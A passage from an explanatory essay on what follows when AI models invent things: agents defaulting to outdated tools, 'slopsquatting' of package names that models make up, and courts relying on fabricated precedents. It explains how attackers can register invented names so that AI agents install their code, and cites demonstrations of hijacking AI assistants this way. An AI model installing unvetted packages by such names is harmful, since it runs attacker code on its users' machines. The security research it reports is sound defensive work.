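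The evidence that agents penalise new designs is firmer, but it comes from a single company. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) reports a test of a new command-line tool for SharePoint Framework, which developers use to extend the company's SharePoint sites. The tool was due to replace a generator that had been in use for years. When testers asked an agent to set up a project, it ran the old generator from memory. It did the same when they explicitly told it to use the new tool, because it interpreted the instruction as imprecise. In another evaluation, the model's reasoning included the possibility that a new tool existed, but the model still chose the established one. The report gives no success rates, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

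The agent at Microsoft chose a generator that was out of date rather than invented, but the pressure on the maker is the same. A company that wants to do something differently must either keep the old way working or spend effort teaching models the new one. Microsoft recommends teaching them. It advises shipping an instruction file on the first day, telling agents plainly not to use the old command, and publishing plenty of examples before the next models are trained. It also advises choosing a distinctive name, because models confuse a generic name like "the new CLI" with whatever already fits the description. Niki warns that models "just won't 'get it'" when a design is new and unique, but an unusual name may help a new tool even if unusual behaviour counts against it.

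Niki replies to that warning that few programmers are doing anything unique, and that the obvious design is the best one for most APIs. This may well be true of a command for creating a database record. But a minority of designs differ from the obvious one for a good reason, and their makers will see the most wrong guesses and feel the most pressure to change.

The growth of interfaces is easier to document than its effects. Yegge's own description shows that Beads became very complex, and he says its command line is meant for agents, not humans. Agents may cope with 100 subcommands better than people do, but somebody still has to maintain those subcommands. Yegge told Software Engineering Daily that he has to remember the entire surface of his projects and is sometimes embarrassed to ask a model how a part of them works. He also said that developers must prune features aggressively. He called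 the Beads code "garbage" at the time, though he blamed a backlog of code reviews and did not suggest that the aliases were at fault. Pruning features is also harder than adding them because, according to the UT Austin slides, changing a behaviour breaks any software that relies on it.

Holovaty's discomfort is about who decides what a company works on, which measurements can't settle. A firm that builds what its customers want is doing its job, but these customers wanted the importer at Soundslice because a chatbot had told them it already existed, and OpenAI paid none of the cost of building it. A small firm can spend a few hours on such work. A year's plan of features based on other companies' errors would be harder to defend, even if each feature passed the cost test on its own.

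Only Soundslice could add the missing importer to its website, but anyone can register an unused package name that a model has invented and decide what people will install under it.

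## Invented package names that others register

Programmers install shared code by typing its name. The command `pip install` followed by a name downloads the package registered under that exact name on PyPI, the Python registry, and npm does the same for JavaScript. The package's code then runs on the programmer's computer, either during installation or when a program first loads it. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails.

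An invented name is harmless at first because the install command fails, and the programmer loses a minute and looks for something else. But anyone with an email address can publish a package for free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first upload, as Churilov points out. Once somebody registers the name, the same command installs whatever that person uploaded.

When a chatbot recommends an invented package for reading PDF files, it falsely implies that the package exists and can read them. Soundslice made both kinds of claim true by writing a working importer. Someone who registers an invented package name only has to make the package exist. The programmer then no longer gets the error message, which was the best sign that the model had made up the name.

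Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, named this practice "slopsquatting", according to The Register's *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* (2025). "Slop" is a rude word for AI output, and typosquatting is the older trick of registering misspellings of popular names. In another trick, called dependency confusion, attackers learn the names of a company's private packages, publish malware under those names on a public registry, and hope the company's computers fetch the public version by mistake.

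### Who registers the names

People other than attackers also end up holding package names that models invent. Security researchers upload empty packages to see how many people try to install them, or to keep attackers from taking the name. When npm removes malware, it often puts its own placeholder under the name. Other names belong to programmers who wrote a genuine package and chose a name that a model would also be likely to generate.

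*Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) describes how a programmer can be sent to the wrong package even when nobody registered it to deceive people. A programmer who asks an AI model for a Python tool to extract tables from PDF files may be told to install `tabula`, which formats tables as plain text and had its last release in November 2012. The PDF tool is `tabula-py`.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) suggest that such names are very common. They gave 300 programming requests to a small open-weight model, with a larger one as a fallback, and their software flagged 179 package recommendations as hallucinated. Half of these recommendations were for packages that already existed on PyPI, and they call these packages squats or low-quality lookalikes.

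That probably overstates the problem. The software assessed existing packages mainly by how many maintainers they had and whether they linked to GitHub, without inspecting their code. It also collected package names from import statements, but the name that loads a package can differ from the name that installs it. For example, programmers install the image library Pillow but load it as `PIL`. Of the 90 flags for existing packages, 46 were for `pil` and `faiss`, the normal import names for two well-known libraries, so many of those flags may have been raised on correct code.

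### How one invented command reached 237 repositories

The best-documented case of a single invented name is `react-codeshift`. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) gives its history. Charlie Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, had been searching public code and documentation for `npx` commands that named packages nobody had published. `npx` comes with npm and downloads and runs a package in one step.

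A language model had apparently merged the names of two real tools into `react-codeshift`. Facebook's `jscodeshift` rewrites JavaScript code automatically, and `react-codemod` is a collection of such rewrites for React, a library for building web pages. On October 17, 2025, a single commit, or saved set of changes, added 47 machine-written skill files to a public GitHub repository. At least two of them contained instructions for agents to run `react-codeshift`, with file paths that looked like those of a real tool. Eriksen saw no sign that a person had reviewed the files.

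Other people then copied the files. About 100 of the copies were forks, which duplicate a whole repository, and one user put the file into more than 30 of their own repositories. One person translated it into Japanese, and another replaced `npx` with a rival program but kept the invented name. None of these projects was popular, but the name appeared in 237 repositories by the time Eriksen registered it on January 14, 2026.

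This error spread through people and their copying tools, so models did not have to keep repeating it. The skill files had listed the package as real for three months before Eriksen registered it as an empty placeholder.

The placeholder had about 74 downloads on its first day, which is normal because automatic scanners and mirrors fetch every new package. Over the next five days it had four, one, three, one and three. Eriksen says a package nobody wants usually drops to zero after the first day, and attributes the remaining downloads to agents following the skill files. This is plausible, since `npx` asks for permission before downloading a new package and an agent can answer yes. But the counts don't identify who downloaded it, and some of the 12 later downloads could have come from people who had read the same instructions.

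An earlier demonstration drew far more downloads, but their cause is even less certain. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a command-line tool called `huggingface-cli`. Programmers install it with `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`, but models kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli`, which names a package that did not exist. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (March 2024), Lanyado describes uploading an empty package under that name. He also uploaded one with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from scanners.

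Lanyado counted more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 from December 2023 to March 2024, and says it is unclear whether generated code, bad advice on message boards or users' own mistakes caused them. Users' mistakes are a serious possibility here, because anyone who had seen the real command might guess that the package had the same name. According to a report by The Register, preserved in the AI Incident Database, the name also appeared in the installation guide for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project. The project later removed it.

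### Counting invented names in 2026

These cases show that people and agents will install an invented package, but not how often anyone registers one. To measure this, Churilov, an independent researcher, collected thousands of invented names and checked months later which had been registered.

In April 2026, Churilov gave five models the programming questions that Spracklen and colleagues had used on models from 2023 and 2024. Half came from Stack Overflow, a help forum for programmers, and a language model had written the rest. Each model answered each question once, for 199,840 answers in total. In November, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries. A name counted as missing only if two separate methods failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If somebody had created the package after the model named it, the name still counted as invented.

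| Model | Invented, share of all package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
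| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst when measured by package mentions but best when measured by answers, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so the table may not be a fair comparison of the models.

The newer models' rates of 3.6% to 5.0% are hardly an improvement on those of the best older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 3.59% on the same questions. The clearest progress is in open-weight models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one in the new test, did about as well as the commercial models, whereas older open models did much worse than the commercial models of their time. The questions had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make these rates too low. The study also left out agents that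 can look packages up before recommending them.

Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 88 were for Python and 16 for JavaScript. More than half of the 104 (54) were one character away from the name of a registered package. By my count of the published totals, the 104 names make up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented names.

An attacker who registered one of these invented names could reach users of all four companies' models. But only the Ember project can register four of the JavaScript names, because they begin with a prefix it owns.

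Earlier versions of the paper put the number of shared names at 127. They relied on package lists from 2025, so a correct reference to a package published between then and April 2026 looked like a hallucination. They also treated import names such as `PIL` as package names, which made correct import statements look like errors. The total was also miscounted, since the stored data contained 139 names. Version 4, from November 2026, removed 26 names that came only from correct import statements and nine more for other reasons, such as packages that already existed. The corrections also lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

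### The list that became public by accident

On April 29, 2026, Churilov privately sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that monitors packages for malware. The next day, Churilov accidentally published it in the study's public code repository. An open archive also kept a copy, which people downloaded 20 times. Churilov noticed the mistake in July but did not remove the list completely until November, and someone else's copy is still online.

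The accident created a natural experiment, since some invented names were published and similar ones were not. If attackers look for lists of invented names, they should have registered the published names more often than the unpublished ones. Churilov wrote down the comparison method before checking the registries in November. The main comparison group was the 128 names that exactly four of the five models had invented, since these most resembled the published ones.

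Churilov found that people registered 25 of 2,282 invented package names in about six months. They registered one of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 others (1.1%). Among names matched by length and by how often models mentioned them, people registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

With so few registrations, the study could detect only a very large effect. If people normally register 1% of names, publication would have had to raise that to about 10.5% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 95% confidence interval for the main comparison runs from a decrease of 6.9 percentage points to an increase of 2.5. An increase of 2.5 points would more than triple a 1% rate, so the study cannot rule out a substantial effect.

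The test has two other weaknesses. Few people seem to have seen the list, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a popular website printed it. PyPI's security team had also told Churilov that its rules left only 41 of the Python names on the original list open to registration. Churilov doesn't know which names PyPI blocks, and some of the unpublished ones may be blocked too. But blocked names can't be registered, so fewer than 87 names could have been affected by the publicity.

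The overall figure of about 1% in six months is more useful, although it does not show why people registered the names. One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Another was empty, and its publisher said it was reserving the name. The package under the one published name was also empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, which could be attacks or ordinary projects by people who had never heard of slopsquatting.

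The models also suggested at least 23 names, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. The attackers may have chosen those names to imitate a popular package or a company's private one, not because a model suggested them. But a model that still recommends such a name directs people to one that attackers have already used. Placeholders now occupy the 13 npm names.

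### The npm attack of August 2026

In August 2026, somebody published more than 700 malicious npm packages in 48 hours, a much larger attack that seemed to settle whether criminals were using slopsquatting. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* used the term in its title, but its text said only that the names appeared to be slopsquatted "or randomly generated", and it gave no example of a model suggesting one. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, then stated as fact in the headline that the packages exploited AI hallucinations.

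The names probably came from a bank. CloudSEK's *TXTBOOK a supply chain heist rehearsed in public* (2026) traced 993 packages to the same attacker and matched 850 of them to the private packages of T-Bank, a Russian financial group formerly known as Tinkoff. Most of the others were general banking terms. Some names contained the addresses of internal services, such as `sme.rko.conversionpayments.web`, which an outsider could hardly guess. The malware also tried to reach the bank's internal package store before contacting the attacker's servers, apparently to check whether it was running inside the bank.

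This is dependency confusion, and the names looked random only to people who did not know the bank's products. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026), for example, described an attacker automatically combining terms such as `bigops` and `bnpl` with other words, and did not mention hallucination. "BNPL" stands for "buy now, pay later", one of T-Bank's services. CloudSEK found no evidence that any computer at the bank had installed the packages.

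An attack in May, which OpenSourceMalware suspected was by the same people, fits the same explanation. SafeDep (2026) counted 164 packages in the attack's first wave, all numbered 99.99.99. Attackers use such high version numbers because a package manager that finds two packages with the same name may choose the newer version. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) likewise reported that the names copied those of real companies' internal packages.

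An investigator would need a dated record of a model producing a package name before anyone registered it to show that an attacker used a name the model invented. None of the reports on the August attack includes such a record. Red Hot Cyber says that slopsquatting played "a special role" in an earlier npm attack that stole developers' passwords and access tokens, but it also says that many of those packages posed as GitLab and Apache tools. An attacker could have thought of such names without a model. Churilov has a dated record for the one npm name that somebody later registered with malware, but the attacker may still have chosen that name independently.

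### How dangerous the invented names are

At the measured rates, the danger to someone who installs a single package seems small. Suppose that 4% of the packages a model mentions are invented, and that attackers have put malware under one invented name in 2,282, based on the single case confirmed in Churilov's study. About one package mention in 57,000 would then lead to malware. If the 22 packages that Churilov did not inspect were all malicious too, the rate would be about one in 2,500.

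This calculation assumes that attackers choose names at random. But registration is free, so an attacker can take the names that models repeat most often, and a few well-chosen names could reach many more people than the average. The number of people already installing invented packages is unknown. Larson told The Register that counting the attempts is difficult and "likely impossible" without more transparency.

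Agents increase the risk because they can install a package without a person looking at its name. In July 2026, Kovacs reported in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers had used invented names to make popular AI assistants run an outsider's code. Cawley (2026) reported nine vulnerable platforms in *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked*. These demonstrations show that the attack works, but not that criminals use it.

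There is some evidence that criminals also exploit web addresses that models invent. According to SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026), the security group Unit 42 found two cases in which attackers had registered such addresses, one resembling a national postal service's address and the other a bank's. A newly registered address has no bad reputation, so security filters may let it through at first.

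Slopsquatting is a practical attack with very few confirmed victims. The low registration rate is reassuring about the past six months, but attackers could register many more names in an afternoon.

### What registries can do

A registry can stop an attack on a particular name by refusing to let anyone register it. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names for this purpose. It also treats some different spellings as the same name, so an attacker can't register those variants of an existing package's name.

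Some volunteers have tried to protect names by registering them first. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a discussion on the Python community's forum, the founders of a project called SquatGuard said they were worried about likely names for packages that connect models to outside tools. They had begun to hold such names themselves until an institution could take over. One reply advised them to save themselves the work by asking PyPI's administrators to prohibit the names instead. Another participant thought that programmers who rely on AI should deal with the problem, not PyPI.

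If a registry prohibits an invented name, nobody has to maintain an empty package under that name for years or be trusted not to add malware to it later. Both prohibiting a name and registering an empty package can keep a useful name from a programmer who wants it for a real project. Both also require someone to know which names to protect. Spracklen and colleagues found more than 200,000 distinct invented names, and new models will produce others.

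Rules that cover whole groups of names avoid this problem. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix, and only its members can publish packages that begin with it. Lanyado found that many invented names for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, began with reserved prefixes such as those of Microsoft and Google, so attackers could not have used them. The programming language Go has no central registry, and its package addresses include a website or a user account. An attacker often cannot publish at an invented address because somebody else already controls that site or account. Most Python packages have no owner's prefix, and a model can invent a plausible name from ordinary words.

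Schipper argues that the common advice to check whether a package exists before installing it fails when an attacker has registered the name, because the package then exists. Raj and Sahu add a second check, based mostly on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to GitHub. This may catch careless attackers, but a determined one can add a link and a second maintainer.

Eriksen also recommends checking that the expected person or organisation published the package. Anyone who looked up `react-codeshift` after January 2026 would have found that it existed, but that a security researcher had published it, not Facebook or the React team.

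## Courts that give effect to a model's invention

If a judge relies on a court decision that a model invented, the people subject to the judge's order still have to obey it. Nobody can make the invented decision itself real, unlike an invented package name, which anyone can register.

### How a false authority gains force

Judges in common-law countries, such as the United States, India, England and Canada, decide cases partly by following earlier decisions, called precedents. A court must normally follow the rule a higher court used to decide the same point. Lawyers identify a precedent by the parties' names and a citation that shows where the decision was published. For example, "34 Cal.3d 926" means page 926 of volume 34 in the third series of the California Supreme Court's reports. Like package names, citations follow a strict pattern, so a language model can easily write one for a case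 that never existed.

A fake precedent often enters a lawsuit in a lawyer's or litigant's filing, where the other side may catch it. In the Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2026), Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari recounted two English examples. In a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank and another company, 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. In the other, the regulator of English solicitors listed 27 suspect authorities in one man's appeal. He denied using AI and said he had searched Google for "case law in support of mental health problems". The judge thought the regulator had wrongly criticised two of the 27, which were real cases that the man had cited carelessly.

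The legal database Indian Kanoon lists Tilhari's judgment under the wrong name, apparently taken from one of the English cases he quoted. The parties were Gummadi Usha Rani and Sure Mallikarjuna Rao.

Judges and their staff can also introduce errors themselves. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes in them. Senator Chuck Grassley published their explanations that October. Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool.

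If nobody notices a fake precedent in a court order, an appeal court may repeat it, and lawyers in later cases can cite the order, which is genuine. Mixon's *Citation Laundering* describes how fake cases "gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents". A court can also spread a fake case by exposing it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers submitted several opinions that ChatGPT had invented, including one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The judge discussed *Varghese* in the opinion condemning it, and the fake case reached a legal database through that opinion.

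### A pet-custody order in California

In July 2022 a San Diego family court dissolved the domestic partnership of Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz. The judgment did not mention pets. Two years later, Torres asked for shared custody of Kyra, a dog that lived with Munoz. California's Family Code lets judges make orders about the care and ownership of a pet, largely at their discretion.

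Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented her for free. In a letter to Torres's lawyer, Bonar cited *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly decided by the California Supreme Court in 1984, and *Marriage of Teegarden*, supposedly from 1995. She said these cases made the stability of the people involved an important consideration in custody decisions. *Twigg* does not exist, and its citation leads to a criminal case. The real *Teegarden* case dates from 1986 and concerns financial support for a husband with lupus. Munoz also cited *Twigg* in her declaration to the court, and Torres's reply did not question it.

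A court commissioner heard the dispute in September 2024 and denied Torres's request. Trial courts often have a lawyer write up their orders, and the commissioner assigned this one to Torres's lawyer. The lawyer cited both fake cases in the draft as the reason for considering the parties' well-being and stability, and the commissioner approved it.

Torres appealed. The State Bar of California's seminar materials, *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, include the appeal court's opinion in *Campos and Munoz*. The court dismissed the appeal because his lawyers had filed no opening brief, and they did not tell the court that the cases were invented until their second request to revive it. Bonar called the accusation baseless. She insisted that *Twigg* was a legitimate case and supplied two more citations and an exact date of decision, all false. When the court asked her for a copy, she admitted that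 the case did not exist. She said she had assumed somebody had already checked the citations because they were in the lower court's official record, but they were there because she and her client had cited them.

Munoz explained that a paralegal friend had sent her a Reddit article on pet custody, written by "Sassafras Patterdale", a blogger and animal rescuer. The article called *Twigg* a "watershed" case. Bonar conceded that the false details she added later might have come from AI tools. It appeared to the judges that AI had produced the false *Teegarden* citation, but nobody established how *Twigg* got into the Reddit article. AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* therefore goes further than the evidence when it attributes the fake case law to a computer program.

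In March 2026 the three appeal judges held that a court abuses its discretion when it relies "in material part" on fictional cases. They objected that the fake cases might have affected how much weight the commissioner gave the parties' well-being. They did not say that the commissioner had reached the wrong result, or that a judge could not consider well-being.

The judges nevertheless let the order stand, because Torres had forfeited the objection. Someone who could have raised a problem in the trial court, where the judge could still fix it, generally can't raise it for the first time on appeal. Torres's own lawyer had drafted the order and had a duty to check its citations. The judges could have overlooked the forfeiture but declined, because that would have excused the lawyer's failure to check them. They also rejected Torres's request to adopt a multi-factor test for pet custody, because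 he had not supplied a transcript of the hearing or an agreed substitute.

Bonar had to pay $5,000. California appeal courts had recently ordered payments of $1,500 and $1,750 in two similar cases, but the judges considered her conduct more serious because she had defended the fake case with new false details. Munoz kept sole custody of Kyra under an order whose only cited precedents were fictional.

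Eight days later, the court added a footnote about a gap in the state's rules. Since September 2025, California has had standards directing judges who use generative AI to check its output. As written, they do not cover a judge who signs an order that a lawyer wrote. The court said that checking citations was equally important in that situation.

### A divorce order in Georgia

A Georgia appeals court had already reached the opposite result on a similar order. Nimat Shahid wanted to reopen her divorce from Sufyan Esaam. She said he had notified her of the case only by publishing a notice, without trying hard enough to find her after she moved to Texas. The trial court refused, relying on two cases that did not exist.

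In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia noted that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have prepared the order. She had cited the same two cases earlier in the lawsuit. Of the 15 case citations in her appeal brief, 11 were invented or irrelevant to her point.

Shahid, like Torres, had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, Georgia's appeal judges normally presume that the trial court followed the law. They held that Shahid had overcome the presumption by showing that both cases cited in the order were fictional, which made it impossible to review the decision properly. They cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the law allowed.

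The California judges cited *Shahid* as an example of fake cases making an appeal hard to decide. Torres was in a weaker position than Shahid because his own lawyer had written the fake cases into the order.

### Four invented rulings in Andhra Pradesh

The Indian case that Tilhari decided began as a dispute over land in Vijayawada. The court appointed a lawyer to inspect the property. The defendants accused the lawyer of colluding with the other side and asked the trial judge to strike out the lawyer's report. In August 2025 the judge refused, saying the report was one piece of evidence, which the defendants could challenge at the trial.

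The judge cited four rulings in support, one of them dated 1071. The defendants could not find any of them and took the matter to the High Court, which asked the judge to explain. She said she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed its references were genuine. After the High Court's enquiry, she searched for the rulings herself and found none.

Tilhari upheld her order in January 2026. In his view, fictional citations do not invalidate an order if the judge states and applies the law correctly. He would have set the order aside if the AI tool had led her to misstate or misapply the law. He then found real precedents on inspection reports, including two from India's Supreme Court, that supported what she had done.

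The defendants appealed again, and the Supreme Court of India took a much harsher view in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026). In February, Justices Pamidighantam Sri Narasimha and Alok Aradhe declared that basing a decision on fake judgments was "a misconduct", not an error in decision-making, and that legal consequences would follow. Their order was interim, so it did not settle whether the trial judge's decision would survive, but it barred the trial court for the time being from proceeding on the basis of the inspection report.

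*Phantom Precedents*, published by Law and Other Things, reports that by late March the Supreme Court was calling the spread of fake judgments a worldwide problem of epidemic proportions. At a hearing in May, the two justices asked the Bar Council of India, which regulates the country's lawyers, to form an expert committee. Shrivastava (2026), in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, reports that they also blamed the problem on the lack of "sovereign" language models. That explanation is doubtful, because the causes of hallucination that Kalai and colleagues describe would affect an Indian model as much as any other. Shrivastava also writes that a litigant had cited the four rulings, but the trial judge told the High Court that they came from her own AI tool.

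### Six authorities in an insolvency case

The same two justices soon heard a larger case of the same kind. In 2013 Jammu and Kashmir Bank gave an Indian power company a credit line of 2 billion rupees, and another company, Essel Infraprojects, guaranteed the debt. After the borrower defaulted, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to start insolvency proceedings against Essel, claiming about 874 million rupees. Essel replied that its obligation had passed to a different company in a 2014 restructuring.

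The National Company Law Tribunal sided with the bank in *Jammu and Kashmir Bank Limited v. Essel Infraprojects Limited* on August 28, 2024. Its two members answered Essel's objections one at a time and supported most of their answers with a quotation from a Supreme Court judgment. The Supreme Court later checked the six judgments they cited and found something wrong with every one.

| Authority as the tribunal cited it | What the tribunal used it to show | What the Supreme Court found |
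|---|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure* | A guarantor stays bound while the debt is valid | The citation belongs to a case with other parties, and the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India* | Asking for extra security does not cancel the original guarantee | Correct citation, non-existent paragraph |
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate* | A guarantee can survive a corporate restructuring | Non-existent citation |
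| *V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications* | A petition can succeed without stating the date of default | Non-existent citation |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* | A secured lender keeps its rights when the property changes hands | Correct citation, non-existent paragraph |
| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India* | A broad power of attorney covers starting insolvency proceedings | Non-existent citation |

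*Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank* are real cases, so checking only whether each case existed would not have revealed the fault. A reader had to open the judgments and look for the quoted words. One clue was that several of the quotations describe the court from outside, with phrases such as "The Supreme Court held that", as a summary would but a judgment usually would not.

The tribunal's order put an insolvency professional in charge of Essel, suspended its directors and stopped lawsuits against it. One director, Pooja Ramesh Singh, appealed. In September 2025 the appeal tribunal dismissed her case and listed all six authorities in a single paragraph without noticing that anything was wrong. It also had a sound basis for its conclusion, because under clause 8 the guarantee would survive a merger. *Essel Infraprojects Limited*, a page kept by India's insolvency regulator, IBBI, shows that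 the Supreme Court issued a stay on September 22, nearly 13 months after the first order.

At the Supreme Court, Singh's lawyer pointed out that the authorities were fake. The bank filed an affidavit saying that its lawyers had cited none of them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The justices accepted that the six authorities were false and had little doubt that AI had produced them.

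On July 2, 2026, the Supreme Court of India declared in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* that a decision relying on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the false material had a direct bearing on the outcome. Even "an iota" of such material is enough to require a court to set the decision aside. The justices compared fake precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. Their rule excludes Tilhari's approach, although they did not mention his judgment.

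They cancelled both tribunals' orders without saying whether Essel owed the money. They told the National Company Law Tribunal to decide the bank's petition again, preferably within two weeks, but it took 53 days. In *Jammu And Kashmir Bank Limited v. Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2026), two new members of the tribunal also ruled for the bank and put the same insolvency professional in charge. This time the ruling relied on the clauses of the guarantee, the Indian Contract Act and different precedents.

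### Invented rules

Looking up a fake case is enough to expose it, but the rule it is cited for may be good law, bad law or something in between. Courts can adopt the rule people cited *Twigg* for, even though the case isn't real, because judges make law when they decide new questions.

An invented rule is easiest to catch when it contradicts settled law. In Georgia, Lynch asked for legal fees, citing *Johnson v. Johnson*, supposedly a 2009 decision that had awarded them for an appeal. The state's courts had ruled for more than 30 years that the statute she relied on did not allow this, so the judges could tell the claim was wrong without finding the case. Invented wording in a statute is also fairly easy to check. The Supreme Court of India mentions an English case, *Cork v. Smith* (2026), in which a junior lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons accepted an AI program's made-up quotation from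 a statute, and the English High Court questioned it.

*Twigg* was more dangerous because there was little real law to contradict it. Torres argued that his appeal raised a new question about pet custody, and Bonar replied that *Twigg* and *Teegarden* had already settled it. If the appeal judges had approved the commissioner's reasoning in their published opinion, the parties' emotional stability might have become a recognised factor in California pet-custody cases, even though the case behind it was fictional. The judges avoided this by declining to decide what the test should be.

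In all these lawsuits, the courts that relied on invented rules applied them to the parties before them. None of the judgments mentions an unrelated case in which another court followed the same invention. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because the second court could cite the first court's real order without mentioning the fake precedent behind it.

The Essel dispute shows how this could happen. When the bank returned to the tribunal in 2026, it relied on another order the tribunal had made that January in related proceedings. In that order, the tribunal held that the guarantee had not passed to the other company, as it had in the tainted 2024 order. The January ruling may have rested entirely on real law, but the tribunal did not say whether it did when it later described the ruling, so a reader would have to trace the ruling's citations.

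### Voiding the decision or keeping the result

Under the Indian Supreme Court's rule, any decision that relies on a fake precedent is void. Tilhari would have kept every result that real law supports. The better remedy depends largely on how much choice the law left to the judge.

If the law allows only one answer, an appeal court can replace the fake precedents with real ones and do little harm. The Andhra Pradesh order comes close to such a case. The trial judge had only postponed the argument about the inspection report until the trial, as the real precedents allowed. A new hearing would probably have produced the same order with real citations, while further delaying a lawsuit that had been running since 2019.

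This doesn't work for a decision like the one about Kyra, because real law might have allowed the commissioner either to grant visits or to refuse them. An appeal court could not identify a single correct result and keep it. Nobody can know what the commissioner would have done without *Twigg*. The fair remedy is a new decision, and Torres would have had a strong claim to one if his own lawyer had not drafted the order.

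The insolvency case falls between these two. The bank won both times, but Essel got a proper answer at the second hearing. Essel argued that, under two sections of the Contract Act, a letter from 2017 had replaced or cancelled its guarantee, and the new members explained why those sections did not apply. The original members had dismissed a similar argument using invented quotations, without discussing the Act.

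A strict rule is simple to apply because appeal judges don't have to guess how much a fake case influenced a colleague. It also gives everyone involved a strong reason to check citations before the judge signs. However, much of the harm falls on people who did nothing wrong. Jammu and Kashmir Bank lost its order even though, by its own account, its lawyers had cited none of the six authorities. The Supreme Court told the Bar Council to prepare disciplinary rules for advocates who cite fake cases. It called a judge's reliance on them "a serious lapse" but set out no similar process for judges. Fines like those imposed on Bonar and Lynch fall on the lawyer responsible.

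Lawyers can also abuse the strict rule. A lawyer who has lost a case and has to write up the order could insert an invented precedent, wait, and then ask a higher court to void the decision. The California judges did not accuse Torres's lawyer of doing this, but under their forfeiture rule the attempt would fail. The Indian rule, as written, has no exception for a party who caused the problem. The justices also did not explain what happens to old, unappealed decisions that cite fake cases. If such a decision is "no decision", people who relied on it years ago could face difficulty.

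The California test seems the better general rule. The outcome depends on whether the court relied on the fake cases in a way that mattered, and whether the person complaining had a fair chance to object earlier. It can still produce uncomfortable results, as it did in *Campos and Munoz*, where the judges upheld an order after calling it an abuse of discretion. It also relies on the parties noticing the fake in time. Torres's side missed *Twigg* for about a year after the hearing, and in the insolvency case an entire appeal went by before the Supreme Court heard that the authorities were false.

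### Damages for a chatbot's false promise

A court can also attach legal consequences to a chatbot's statement while recognising that it is false. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the chatbot had misstated the airline's own policy.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about its reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for a refund within a week, but Air Canada refused.

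Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's public release, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The legal reasoning would also apply to a chatbot that did.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a member of the body that handles small claims in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. This required Moffatt to show that:

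- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care;
- it made an untrue or misleading statement;
- it did so negligently;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement;
- this reliance caused a loss.

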